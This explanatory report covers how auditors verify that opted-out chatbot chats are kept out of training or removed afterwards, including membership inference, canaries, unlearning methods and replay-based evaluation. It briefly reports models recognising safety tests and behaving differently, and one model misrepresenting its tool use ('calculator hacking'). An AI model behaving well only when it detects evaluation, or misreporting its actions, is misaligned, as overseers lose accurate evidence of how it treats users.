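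A better defence is to stop the provider from choosing the batches. Choi and colleagues derive the order of the training data from a hash of the entire dataset. Removing the medication chat from the list changes the hash and so the order of the data, which means the forged log no longer matches the checkpoints. *zkUnlearner* (2025) selects batches with randomness that outsiders can verify, but finds that this fails if another record has an almost identical gradient. It therefore requires the provider to prove how similar the records' updates are, so that an auditor can spot a likely substitute. Publishing a hash of the log during training would also help, because the provider would then have to forge the log before knowing which user would complain.

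### Paraphrases and derived data

Even a perfect proof that the medication chat is absent covers only that exact record, because changing one character changes the hash. If the provider deletes the user's name from the chat and trains on the rest, it can still prove that the original isn't in the dataset.

*Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) describes exact membership as an unclear target, because a paraphrase can preserve sensitive information without matching the original, and a text outside the training data can overlap heavily with one in it. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that definitions of membership should also account for provenance and preprocessing.

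Eisenhofer and colleagues give each record a unique identifier, so the same question from two users counts as two records. But they acknowledge that a dishonest provider could add a deleted record again under a new identifier. An auditor who found the copy would struggle to prove that it was the deleted record, because many users ask the same common questions, such as whether they can take ibuprofen with blood-pressure tablets.

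A useful proof of absence would therefore have to cover data derived from the chat as well, which the provider can identify only if its provenance records are complete. The provider would also need a proof for each stage of training, since data absent from the fine-tuning set may still have been used to train the base model.

### Testing the model for one chat

Membership inference starts from the model instead of the records. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) defined the basic problem as using access to a model to determine whether a given record was in its training data. For language models, the usual evidence is how well the model predicts the text, since training on a passage makes it more predictable.

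A model can predict some text well without having trained on it, so a stronger test compares the model with a reference model that didn't train on the passage. The ideal reference would be an identical model trained without that passage, but such a model normally doesn't exist.

Results on large language models have been mixed. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that existing attacks mostly did little better than chance. Some studies reported better results but were flawed, because they compared older texts that the model had trained on with newer texts that it hadn't. Das and colleagues showed that software could beat the published attacks on several such benchmarks by telling the two groups of texts apart without using the model. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) tested a more powerful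 method that uses many reference models, and found that it could work, but with limited success.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They matched thousands of pairs of documents on source, length and difficulty, then randomly chose one document from each pair to insert into the training data. With these documents added, they repeated the final 50-billion-token stage of pretraining for OLMo 2 1B, an open model with a billion parameters. The original developer's run, which used the same data in the same order without the inserted documents, served as the reference. The main results cover 4,832 pairs in which the model was trained on the inserted document once.

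They report each test's AUC, the chance that the test scores a random document from the training data higher than a random one from outside it. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Reference model | AUC | Matched pairs needed to detect a collection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 to 0.57 | Not reported |
| The published model from before this stage | 0.60 | 87 |
| A model trained on the same data in a different order, without the inserted documents | 0.75 | 14 |
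| The identical run without the inserted documents | 0.77 | 13 |

The test had an AUC of 0.77, but it caught only 3.8% of the used documents when its threshold was set to wrongly flag 1% of the unused ones. A refined version caught 8.8%.

False alarms can outnumber correct detections when few of the tested chats were used in training. Suppose an auditor tests 100,000 opted-out chats, of which 200 entered training by mistake. A test that detects 4% of the chats used in training and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag about eight of the 200, along with nearly 1,000 chats that the provider never trained on.

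Repeated exposure makes documents much easier to detect. For scientific papers, the detection rate rose from 6% after one exposure to 41% after four and 79% after eight, though these figures come from only about 100 pairs at each level. Short, formulaic texts were also easier to detect. With a separate threshold for each kind of document, the test detected 52% of posts from the question-and-answer network StackExchange. Short chats might resemble those posts more than scientific papers, but nobody has shown that the result applies to chats.

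The timing of the test also matters, because the trace of a document was strongest just after the model trained on it. For documents from early in the run, at most 21% of that peak remained by the end. Fine-tuning the model into a chatbot afterwards removed little more, leaving 89% of the average effect. An auditor with access to the saved checkpoints could test the medication chat at each one and look for a sudden jump in its trace, which would be more sensitive than testing only the finished model.

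Collections are far easier to detect than single documents, because small effects add up across documents. Thirteen matched pairs gave an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the collection, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. A provider that accidentally trained on every opted-out chat would therefore be much easier to catch than one that used a single chat. But the auditor would need comparable chats that the provider had certainly not used, as well as a good reference model. For a commercial chatbot, only the provider is likely to have such a model.

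### Knowing the false-positive rate

Before accusing a provider of training on the chat, an auditor has to know how often the test would give the same result for a model that wasn't trained on it. Zhang, Das and colleagues argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) that ordinary membership inference can't supply this rate. Measuring it would require models trained without the chat but otherwise the same, and retraining a large model for each accusation is far too expensive. Testing other texts instead doesn't solve the problem, because they may differ from the chat in ways unrelated to training.

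Banaei and colleagues' experiment shows how misleading this can be. Training on scientific papers also made similar papers that the model had never seen more predictable. This shift was nearly twice as large as the additional effect of training on a particular paper itself. A provider that had trained on thousands of consenting users' questions about blood pressure could therefore appear to have used the medication chat, even if it had excluded that chat.

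Canaries avoid the problem. A canary is a unique piece of text that someone plants in data to see whether a model learns it. The test gets its false-positive rate from a random choice that the auditor makes:

1. The auditor writes 1,000 versions of a sentence that differ only in a random detail, such as three unrelated objects next to which the user keeps her tablets.
2. She picks one version at random, puts it in a chat from an account that has refused training, and keeps the other 999 secret.
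3. When the provider releases a new model, she measures how well it predicts each version and ranks them.

If the model never trained on the chat, the planted version is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The chance that it comes first is

```
p = 1 / 1,000 = 0.001
```

If it comes fifth, *p* is 5/1,000, or 0.005. The calculation needs no reference model and no assumptions about how the model works, because the auditor's random pick can't have affected a model that wasn't trained on the data. The auditor does have to fix the scoring method before looking at the results. She also has to count all her attempts, since testing 1,000 models that weren't trained on the data would produce about one first place by chance.

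Canaries are harder to use on a real chatbot. One exposure may leave too faint a trace, so the auditor might plant the same sentence from several accounts, but software that removes duplicates could then delete it. A privacy filter could mask a random account number and leave the rest of the chat in the training set, so a canary made of ordinary words is a better choice. Many commercial services also don't reveal the probabilities needed for the ranking. *Winter Soldier* (2025) partly solves this with training texts crafted to teach a model a secret response. The owner of the texts needs to see only the model's top few predictions, and a standard statistical test gives the chance of getting that many matches with the secret response by luck.

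The transparency policy paper calls canaries and watermarks (hidden statistical patterns in text) "indisputable" evidence of data use. That is slightly too strong when the question is whether a provider broke a purpose limit. A canary can show that a planted sentence reached the training data, but not how. The auditor still has to rule out a leak from her own files and check that the provider's terms didn't allow the use, for example because a safety classifier had flagged the chat.

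A model can also reveal what it was trained on by reproducing it. If it outputs a long, unique passage word for word, coincidence is not a plausible explanation. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) used this reasoning to show that commercial models had memorised books. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) recommends running the same procedure on texts from outside the training data, where any apparent success must be a false alarm. Extraction is less likely to help the user with the blood-pressure tablets, because her chat is short and much of it could have come from anyone.

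### Why a negative result means little

A sound test can establish that a provider used a chat in training, but it cannot rule that out if it finds no trace of the chat.

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model trained on the medication chat. She runs the test that, according to figures from Banaei and colleagues, catches 3.8% of used documents and wrongly flags 1% of unused ones. A positive result raises her estimate to 79%. A negative result lowers it only to 49%, so a provider that published the negative result as proof of compliance would be misleading people.

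Controls can make a negative result more informative. The auditor could plant similar canaries from accounts that allow training and from accounts that refuse it. If she found most of the permitted canaries in the next model and none of the refused ones, that would be good evidence that the opt-out had worked for those accounts. If she found neither, then either the test was too weak or the provider hadn't trained on any of the chats yet. Even the first result wouldn't cover a chat that took a different route through the company, such as one an engineer copied from the abuse-monitoring log.

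### Evaluation leaves no trace in the weights

Membership inference, canaries and extraction all depend on what the weights contain. Evaluation doesn't change the weights, so these methods would give the same results whether or not the provider had tested a model on the medication chat. If the chat was used only for evaluation, the training log would also correctly show no use of it.

If the provider uses a test set to choose which of eight candidate models to release, the choice carries at most three bits of information from the entire set, far too little to reveal one chat. A later test could find the chat only if developers then trained on it or on something derived from it.

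The provider could commit to its test sets with a hash tree and prove that the chat isn't in any of them, but an auditor couldn't tell whether the list of test sets was complete. A training log has to account for the released weights, so a missing step can leave a gap that re-running might expose, whereas omitting a test from the list leaves no such gap. Liu and Sharma's system covers only training, although they suggest extending it to other kinds of work. For now, evidence about evaluation has to come from records of who or what opened the chat, such as a key service's log of the programs it allowed to decrypt the chat.

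## Removing data after training, and verifying the removal

A user who opts out late wants to know whether the provider can remove her chat from a model that may have been trained on it. If she asked about her blood-pressure tablets with the training setting on, and switched it off after the next model came out, she doesn't need a test to find out whether the chat could have entered training. The provider will readily agree that it may have used the chat.

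Opting out at Anthropic or OpenAI doesn't remove a user's data from models already trained on it, and Microsoft likewise promises only to exclude future conversations from training. Under Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms*, deleting a conversation also only keeps it out of future training.

A formal erasure request may not achieve much more. Anthropic's help page on such requests is mainly for people whose data it collected incidentally, for example from public websites. The company says there that it doesn't link this data to individuals, which limits its ability to find one person's data. It asks people who are worried about Claude's answers to send screenshots and their prompts. This is a sensible way to deal with a model that reveals someone's address, but the woman's complaint is about what the model trained on, and she may never see any sign of that in an answer.

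The proposed remedy is unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the chosen data. The surest method is to train a new model from scratch without that data. Doing this for every request would be too expensive for a large model, so most research is on cheaper methods.

### Exact and approximate unlearning

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) sets the strictest standard, exact unlearning. As before, *z* is the medication chat, *D* is the training set and *A* is the training procedure. *U* is the procedure that removes *z* from the trained model. Unlearning is exact if the models that *U* produces have the same probability distribution as those *A* would produce from *D* without *z*.

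Different datasets can lead to the same weights, so an auditor can't tell from the finished model whether exact unlearning took place, and needs evidence about the procedure that produced the model.

Approximate unlearning allows a small difference. In its usual form, borrowed from differential privacy, two conditions must hold for every set *T* of possible models:

```
P[unlearned model in T]  ≤ e^ε × P[retrained model in T] + δ
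P[retrained model in T]  ≤ e^ε × P[unlearned model in T] + δ
```

If ε is 0.1, no outcome is more than about 10.5% more likely under one procedure than under the other, apart from the small allowance δ. If both are zero, the unlearning is exact. For simple statistical models, one way to meet the conditions is to move the weights one calculated step towards where retraining would have put them, then add noise to mask the remaining difference. Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that researchers developed nearly all methods proven to meet such conditions for models like classifiers, and that these methods don't carry over easily to generative AI. Most unlearning methods for language models come with no value of ε.

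Bourtoule and colleagues argue that training with differential privacy from the start cannot replace removing data after training, because it limits each record's influence without eliminating it. It cannot eliminate the influence of every record, because the model would then learn nothing.

Abdullah X removes data exactly in a different sense, by replaying a training run from its log. The system loads the last checkpoint saved before the deleted data first appeared and repeats the training that followed, leaving an empty slot wherever the deleted data had been. In tests, all 2.8 billion parameters of one model were bit-for-bit identical to those of a separate run that followed the same plan without the data.

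How much training the provider must repeat depends on when the model first saw the data. In a run that goes through its data once, a single random chat appears halfway through on average, so the provider repeats half the run. With 50 random chats, the earliest appears about 2% of the way in on average, so the provider repeats nearly the whole run. The tests also used single chips with fixed software, and a run spread over thousands of chips would be far harder to repeat exactly.

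### SISA: training in separate pieces

Bourtoule and colleagues' own method makes deletion cheaper by limiting how far each record's influence can spread. They call it SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated:

1. The provider divides the training data into shards, with each record in only one.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard, and these models never exchange information.
3. It adds each shard's data in slices and saves the model before each new slice.
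4. To answer a query, it combines the models' predictions, for example by majority vote.
5. To delete a record, it goes back to the model saved before that record's slice and retrains from there. The other models stay as they are.

With 20 shards, one deletion affects one model, trained on 5% of the data. Slicing reduces the work further, by up to a third on average. The savings shrink quickly when requests arrive together, because random requests fall in different shards. If the provider has *S* shards and handles *K* requests at once, the expected share of shards that it must retrain is

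```
1 - (1 - 1/S)^K

20 shards,  1 request:    5%
20 shards, 10 requests:  40%
20 shards, 50 requests:  92%
```

In experiments with 20 shards and 50 slices, SISA handled eight deletions from shopping records 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and 18 deletions from house-number photos 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on both. On ImageNet, a much harder image-recognition task, SISA handled 39 deletions only 1.36 times as fast as full retraining. Accuracy there (counting an answer as right if it was among the model's top five) fell by 19.45 points, because each model had seen too few examples of each kind of object.

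That is discouraging for a chatbot, which needs a lot of data and would have to run all 20 models to write every word. A more plausible design would pretrain one base model without any user chats and use shards only for fine-tuning. Bourtoule and colleagues tried something similar with images and ten shards, and the loss in top-five accuracy fell to under one point. But the speed advantage disappears once a batch contains about three times as many deletion requests as there are shards. With 20 shards, that is about 60 requests, which a popular chatbot could easily receive in an hour.

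### Modules that can be switched off

Other designs keep one model but confine each source of data to its own part of the model. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) starts from a model with 7 billion parameters, trained on public text. Each data owner copies part of it, called an expert, and trains the copy on private data while the public part stays frozen. A router then selects which experts process each word fragment. Removing an expert removes everything the model learned from that owner's data, with no retraining.

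In a version with public text and three other datasets, the combined model averaged 47.8 on 24 tasks, compared with 36.9 for the public model alone. A model trained on everything together scored 46.3 with the same amount of computing and 51.5 with twice as much. Keeping the datasets separate therefore lowered performance little or not at all for the same computing, though a provider with twice the computing could gain nearly four points by training on everything together. Removing the news expert from a larger version made it worse at writing news and changed little on unrelated tasks.

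The guarantee covers only data that was in the module. Shi and colleagues used a classifier to separate news from ordinary web pages, so any article it missed would have stayed in the public part. A chatbot provider could put all user chats in one expert and drop it if a regulator objected. This wouldn't help a user who wanted only her own chat removed, because the provider would still have to retrain the expert on everyone else's.

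*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a method that works at a much finer scale. The researchers trained a billion-parameter model on Wikipedia and made each of about 6 million articles separately removable. Each relevant layer has 500 shared neurons, which are always active, and a pool of 8,000 others. An article's title determines which 100 of the pool are active while the model trains on that article. Facts that appear in many articles collect in the shared neurons. Facts from a single article collect mostly in the 100 selected for it, where fewer other articles interfere with them. To unlearn an article, the provider stops activating that article's combination of pool neurons.

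The removal test compared the probability that the model gave to a correct answer with the probability it gave to plausible wrong ones. After removal, the model lost most facts found only in the deleted article and kept those that also appeared in other articles. It also kept some facts that only the deleted article had stated, but a model retrained without the article could guess those too. On standard language tests, the design matched an ordinary model.

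This is the most promising result for individual deletion, because a "source" could as easily be a user as an article. However, each neuron in the pool is shared by about 75,000 articles, so permanently erasing one article's neurons would slightly affect many others, while leaving them switched off keeps the information in the weights. The match with retraining was observed in tests but has not been proven. The model was also trained on every article seven times, whereas it might be trained on a chat only once, which could weaken the separation.

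| Design | What the provider can remove | Work per removal | Cost to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay (Abdullah X) | Any record | Up to the whole run | None |
| SISA | Any record | One shard or more | Small on easy tasks, large on hard ones |
| FlexOlmo | A whole dataset | Almost none | Up to 3.7 points against unrestricted training |
| Ghosal and colleagues' design | One article | Almost none | None found at a billion parameters |

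*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a related design that steers what the model learns from particular kinds of data into separate modules during pretraining. All of these methods have to be set up before training starts, so a provider that didn't do this has to edit the model it already has.

### Editing a finished model

Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, sort the main editing methods into four families. Applied to the medication chat, they would work like this:

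- **Gradient ascent** runs training backwards, changing the weights to make the chat's answer less likely. Most versions also train on other data to limit the damage.
- **Preference optimisation** treats the answer as one that people disliked and trains the model to avoid it. Its objective has a limit, so the training is less likely to wreck the model.
- **Representation editing** changes the model's internal activity when it reads the chat, pushing it towards something neutral.
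- **Distribution shaping** trains the model to match an altered version of its own predictions, in which the chat's words are less likely.

Tiwary and colleagues tested eleven such methods, mainly on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. They checked whether the model had lost the deleted material, whether it had kept everything else, whether an outsider could tell from its answers that something was missing, and whether the provider could show that the deleted data now differed from the rest. No method passed all four tests. Only one preserved the model's performance on the remaining data, and with that method an outsider could still tell that something was missing.

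The third test matters for privacy because if a chatbot becomes unusually evasive about one person, anyone who notices can guess that she asked for her data to be removed.

For the fourth test, the provider measures how much less probable each answer is under the edited model than under the original. A large drop for deleted data and almost none for other data counts as evidence of deletion. Tiwary and colleagues then train the weaker models to produce this pattern. Finally, they have the original model draft each answer and discard any draft that the measurement flags. Average scores for both forgetting and keeping rose from about 0.75 to 0.90.

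This could be a good way to stop a model from repeating something. But it seems a perverse response to withdrawn permission, because every answer the provider sells would still begin with a model trained on the chat. The provider also computes the evidence itself, using a model it has trained to do well on that measurement.

### Why a low recall score proves little

Most tests of unlearning measure how often the model correctly answers questions about the deleted material. A model can do badly on these tests and still hold the information. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) concludes that the vast majority of current gradient-based methods only suppress behaviour under ordinary prompts, and that current benchmarks can't certify removal from the weights.

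Light retraining can help show whether unlearning removed material from a model or only suppressed it. When Ghosal and colleagues used ordinary gradient unlearning to remove the Harry Potter books from a model, a retraining attack brought the material back in fewer than ten steps. Their own design resisted the same attack. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) presents a method meant to make a model forget everything outside a chosen field. After this unlearning, fine-tuning on 400 ordinary examples raised the success rate of attacks seeking harmful answers to about 40%. These rates are weak evidence of how easily the medication chat would return, because famous books and broad harmful abilities are much more deeply embedded in a model than one chat. But they show that a model can score well straight after unlearning because the material is suppressed.

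Supposedly unlearned information can resurface without anyone attacking the model. Providers routinely quantise models, which means rounding their weights to fewer digits so that they are cheaper to run. Ghosal and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which quantisation alone recovered such information. A likely reason is that unlearning methods change the weights only slightly, to avoid harming the rest of the model, and rounding can undo these changes. Auditors should therefore test the version that users receive.

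An average score can hide chats that unlearning failed to remove. Suppose a provider unlearns 400 chats and reports that the model now reproduces only 5% of their contents. The model might reproduce a few words from each chat, or it might reproduce 20 chats in full. Unlearning has done nothing for the users whose chats are among those 20, and unusual chats, such as those that mention a rare drug or contain a long exact passage, are probably more likely to be among them. The provider should report the worst cases along with the average.

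Even exact unlearning can leave a deleted record exposed. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025) studies attempts to extract data after exact unlearning, using models fine-tuned with and without the deleted material. Someone who kept a copy of the earlier model could compare the two versions' answers and use the largest differences to infer what the provider removed. Providers often keep old versions available for business customers, so a removal is incomplete until they withdraw those versions too.

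### Checks that a dishonest provider can pass

So far this section has assumed an honest provider using a weak removal method. A user may also doubt that the provider did anything to remove the data. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of verification methods, treats verification as necessary because companies offering unlearning may not be honest.

*Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examines two kinds of check. In backdoor verification, a user plants marked data before training, such as deliberately mislabeled pictures. After requesting its deletion, the user checks whether the model still gives the wrong labels. In reproducing verification, the provider logs the retraining, and a verifier re-runs the steps and checks that no batch contains deleted data.

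The main attack passes both checks. The provider retrains from scratch without the deleted records, but wherever the original run used one of them, it substitutes the most similar remaining record, or a batch that would change the weights in nearly the same way. Every logged step is genuine, so the log passes even if the verifier permits no error and backs the check with secure hardware or cryptographic proofs.

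In this attack, the substitute for the woman's chat would probably be someone else's question about ibuprofen. The new model would learn much the same thing about drug interactions without processing her name or her doctor's, so her privacy would hardly suffer. But the provider would undermine the purpose limit, because it would have to keep her chat and consult it to choose the substitute. An auditor could block the attack by requiring the provider to erase the chat before retraining and to choose batches with randomness that outsiders can verify.

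*Evaluating of Machine Unlearning* (2024) notes that existing backdoor schemes generally require changes to the samples before training. Few people mark their chats in case they later want them removed. A provider can also cheat by fine-tuning the model to behave correctly on the records named in the request. *Really Unlearned?* (2024) counters this with linked samples. The user asks for one to be deleted and checks the model's behaviour on another, which the provider doesn't know to fix, but the user still has to plant both in advance.

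A user can verify very little about whether an ordinary chat has been removed from a model. Membership inference usually can't detect a single chat even before unlearning, so failing to detect it afterwards doesn't show that it was removed. She can check whether the chatbot repeats her words when asked, but this only tests whether the output is suppressed.

An auditor with the logs, the saved checkpoints, and the model from before and after the removal can confirm that a particular procedure ran on a particular list of data, and can test whether fine-tuning brings the deleted material back. The auditor still has to trust that the list is complete.

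A regulator can also demand internal records, question staff under threat of penalties, and fine a company for lying. It may not need mathematical proof that a chat's influence is gone, since it can investigate whether the company did what it said it would do and whether that was enough.

### Why unlearning doesn't match legal deletion

Cooper and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and lawyers, argue that unlearning mixes up two aims: removing data's influence on the model's weights, and suppressing what the model outputs. Achieving one doesn't guarantee the other. A filter that blocks the woman's name leaves her chat's influence in the weights, and may even require the provider to keep her name so that the filter can recognise it. Retraining without her chat removes that influence, but the model could still infer her blood pressure from a prompt that describes her, using what it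 learned from similar people.

The law doesn't make clear which aim it requires. Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have their personal data erased, with exceptions. Unlearning researchers often assume that this right extends to models trained on the data, but Cooper and colleagues report that the question is still open. They think deleting an entire model at one person's request would probably be an extreme reading. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice accepted suppression in a different setting, when it required Google to remove links from search results in the EU without necessarily deleting the underlying data.

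Unlearning algorithms start from a list of records to remove, so someone also has to decide beforehand whether a deletion request covers data derived from the chat.

Deadlines are another difficulty. California's privacy law gives businesses 45 days to respond to a deletion request, which they can extend to 90. A company can clear a database in that time, but it can't feasibly retrain a large model for each request. Cooper and colleagues expect judges and regulators to accept reasonable best efforts, and not to seek massive fines if a model still produces something similar to the deleted data after the company has removed it as well as it could and suppressed related answers.

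Cooper and colleagues' argument is weaker against purpose limits than against using unlearning to control what a model can output. The woman objects that the provider used her chat for training without her continuing permission. They accept that where lack of consent is the problem, removing the data from training may be enough, even if the model can still make inferences about her from other people's data. Retraining without her chat is therefore close to the right remedy for her, and the main problem is that it is expensive.

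Handling withdrawals in batches could partly avoid the cost of retraining for each request. Developers replace their models often, so a provider could promise to leave all withdrawn chats out of the next base model it trains from scratch, and to retire the old model by a fixed date. The user would wait months, but she would get something close to exact unlearning at little extra cost. The promise would fail if the new model learned from the old one's answers, or from a reward model trained on her chat, so the provider would have to replace those answers and retrain the reward model too.

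### Orders to delete a model

Regulators can also order a company to delete the whole model. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement or, in copyright cases, model destruction. In 2021, the photo-storage company Everalbum settled Federal Trade Commission charges that it had misled users about its use of facial recognition, and had to delete the models it had developed with their photos. The case closely resembles a broken purpose limit, since people had uploaded the photos for storage and the company used them to develop models.

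Such an order avoids most of the technical problems in unlearning. Nobody has to locate the influence of one photo, choose a value for ε or test whether forgotten material comes back. The regulator only has to establish that the company trained the model on data it shouldn't have used. The order also removes the profit from breaking the rule, whereas a company that only has to unlearn the data can keep a model that is almost as good.

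The remedy is effective because it deletes the whole model, but this also makes it hard to use. Deleting a face-recognition model at a small company is a proportionate response to training on thousands of people's photos without proper permission. But if a faulty filter let a few hundred opted-out chats into the training data of a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people rely on, deleting the chatbot would harm many more people than the fault did. A large provider can therefore reasonably expect to keep its model after a small breach, which weakens the threat of deletion in the cases where purpose limits are most likely to fail.

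A deletion order also covers only what it lists. If the company has used the model to generate synthetic training data or train a smaller model, and the order doesn't list them, the company can keep them, along with some of what the original model learned. If the company has published the weights, regulators can't recall the copies other people have.

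## What excluded data costs in evaluation coverage

If the controls described so far work, a provider has fewer real conversations to test its next model on, and the remaining ones may not be typical. Evaluation coverage is the share of real situations and possible failures that a set of tests can reveal. The loss of coverage depends on how many conversations the provider excludes and whether its models misbehave more often in those than in the rest.

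The best evidence of what real conversations are worth comes from OpenAI's replay evaluation, which the company calls Deployment Simulation.

### What OpenAI learned by replaying conversations

Developers usually test a model's safety on prompts that somebody wrote or picked because they were likely to cause trouble. Williams and colleagues describe three weaknesses of this approach. The prompts may not cover everything people do with the model, they are a poor guide to how often a failure will happen in ordinary use, and the model may detect a test and behave differently.

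Having the new model answer a random sample of real conversations avoids much of this. The researchers had a grading model check its answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about tool use. After the release, the same grader checked a sample of the new model's real conversations, so the researchers could compare each forecast with what had happened.

The study used about 700,000 conversations from GPT-5.4 and 200,000 from each of three earlier GPT-5 models. None of the grader's 20 categories covers bad medical advice. If a model had given a dangerous answer about ibuprofen, the grader would have counted it only if the answer fit one of those categories, such as making up facts or hiding uncertainty.

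The main alternative to the replay was Challenging Prompts, a collection of past conversations in which OpenAI's models had misbehaved. When the real rate of some misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next, the replay predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 of 13 (54%). Three of those 13 cases concern extremist content, which no model produced on the Challenging Prompts, so that test couldn't predict any change and missed all three. Without them, the replay was right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7 of 10. Counting them seems fair, because a test that can't detect a kind of failure has poor coverage, but the gap between the two methods comes from very few cases.

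The replay did less well against a much simpler forecast, that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 had. The researchers' first preregistered hypothesis, that the replay would be more accurate, failed. The replay scored better in 11 of 20 categories but no better on average, partly because the two models behaved alike in many categories. Where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay came closer in 8 of 11 categories. This doesn't show that a provider can manage without user data, because OpenAI knew GPT-5.2's misbehavior rates only from grading its users' conversations.

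The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Assuming no change would have predicted 11. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to test software that didn't reproduce the live service closely enough. To check, they had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations, so that a change in what users were asking couldn't explain any difference. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the service, their largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

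Most forecasts were much more accurate than that one. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5 times, so if the real rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15.

Real conversations have another advantage, which is that models rarely mistake them for tests. The researchers showed GPT-5.2 complete exchanges and asked it whether each one came from real use or from an evaluation:

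| Source of the exchange | Share that GPT-5.2 classified as an evaluation |
|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% |
| Replay | 5.12% |
| Traditional tests | 98.9% to 100%, depending on the test |

GPT-5.2 reasoned explicitly about being evaluated in 26.8% of cases in one group of tests for scheming, compared with 0.018% in real use. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, adding more tests of the same kind won't show how it treats users.

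### Conversations missing from the study

The replay covered only the ChatGPT traffic that OpenAI was able and willing to use. The last column below gives examples of failures that could be common in the missing conversations and rare in the rest.

| Missing conversations | Likely reason | What the replay could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chats of users who opted out | The users' choice | Failures on subjects that make people opt out |
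| Temporary Chats | OpenAI doesn't use them to improve its models | Bad advice on matters people keep out of their history |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and API | Business terms exclude them by default | Errors by a pharmacy chain's advice chatbot |
| Codex | Not stated | A coding agent deleting the wrong files |
| Chats with attachments | The software couldn't process them | A misread dose on a photographed label |

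Individual opt-outs are only one row of this table, and another exclusion may reduce coverage more. In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) surveyed 906 British adults who used a chatbot at least once a week. Of those who used one at work, 31.3% had given it documents there, and 28.4% of leisure users had given it images. These are shares of people, not conversations, but they suggest that attachments are an ordinary part of chatbot use. OpenAI might gain more coverage by fixing its software than by testing on every opted-out chat.

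OpenAI found a partial workaround for coding agents. Williams and colleagues replayed about 120,000 Codex sessions from the company's employees. A coding agent changes files and calls other programs, which would be dangerous to repeat on live systems, so a second model simulated the programs' responses. At first, a judge comparing a real session with a simulated one picked the simulated one as real only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the second model the original session, a copy of the code from that date, a store of past responses and read-only network access. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the judge couldn't tell the sessions apart.

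A company that lacks customer data can test on its own staff's sessions instead, because it can set the terms on which it uses them. But engineers at an AI company are unlikely to ask for the same things as a pharmacy's web developer.

### How exclusion biases an estimate

The effect of leaving conversations out follows from a weighted average. Let *e* be the share of conversations that the provider excludes, *r_in* the rate of some failure in the conversations it includes, and *r_out* the rate in the excluded ones. The rate across all users is then

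```
true rate = (1 - e) × r_in + e × r_out
```

Suppose a provider excludes 30% of conversations, and a model gives dangerous advice in 10 of every 100,000 included conversations and 40 of every 100,000 excluded ones. The true rate per 100,000 is

```
0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 40 = 7 + 12 = 19
```

The provider's tests would show 10, which understates the truth by almost half.

Dividing the formula by *r_in* shows how far off the measured rate is. If the model fails *k* times as often in excluded conversations as in included ones, the true rate is 1 + *e*(*k* - 1) times the measured one:

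| Share excluded | *k* = 0.5 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 4 | *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.98 | 1.05 | 1.15 | 1.45 |
| 10% | 0.95 | 1.10 | 1.30 | 1.90 |
| 30% | 0.85 | 1.30 | 1.90 | 3.70 |

Most of these errors are no worse than those already in the replay for other reasons. If 5% of conversations are missing, the true failure rate reaches double the measured rate only if the model fails 21 times as often in the missing conversations as in the rest. If 30% are missing, it has to fail a little over four times as often.

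The bias is worst when *r_in* is zero. If a model misreads drug labels only in photographs, and the provider excludes every chat with a photograph, the provider's tests will not detect these errors. Multiplying *r_in* by a correction factor does not help, because the result is still zero.

Excluding data distorts comparisons between models less than it distorts estimates of how often something happens, such as "10 conversations per 100,000." If excluded conversations are four times as risky as included ones with both the old model and the new one, both measured rates are too low by the same factor, and the provider can still tell which model is better.

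That holds only while the same kinds of people keep opting out. Suppose that at first nobody opts out and the provider measures the true rate of 19. A news story about contractors reading chats then leads the users with the riskiest 30% of conversations to opt out. The measured rate drops to 10 without any change in the model, and a new version released that month would look nearly twice as safe as the old one. Williams and colleagues mention privacy updates among the reasons the available conversations could differ from future use.

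### Why a larger sample doesn't help

A test can also miss a failure by chance, which is a separate problem. If a failure has probability *p* in each conversation, the chance of seeing none in *n* conversations is (1 - *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean result leaves plausible:

```
(1 - p)^n = 0.05,   so   p ≈ 3 / n
```

A provider that finds no failures in 100,000 conversations can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 30 per million. If it finds none in 1.3 million conversations, that limit falls to roughly 2 per million.

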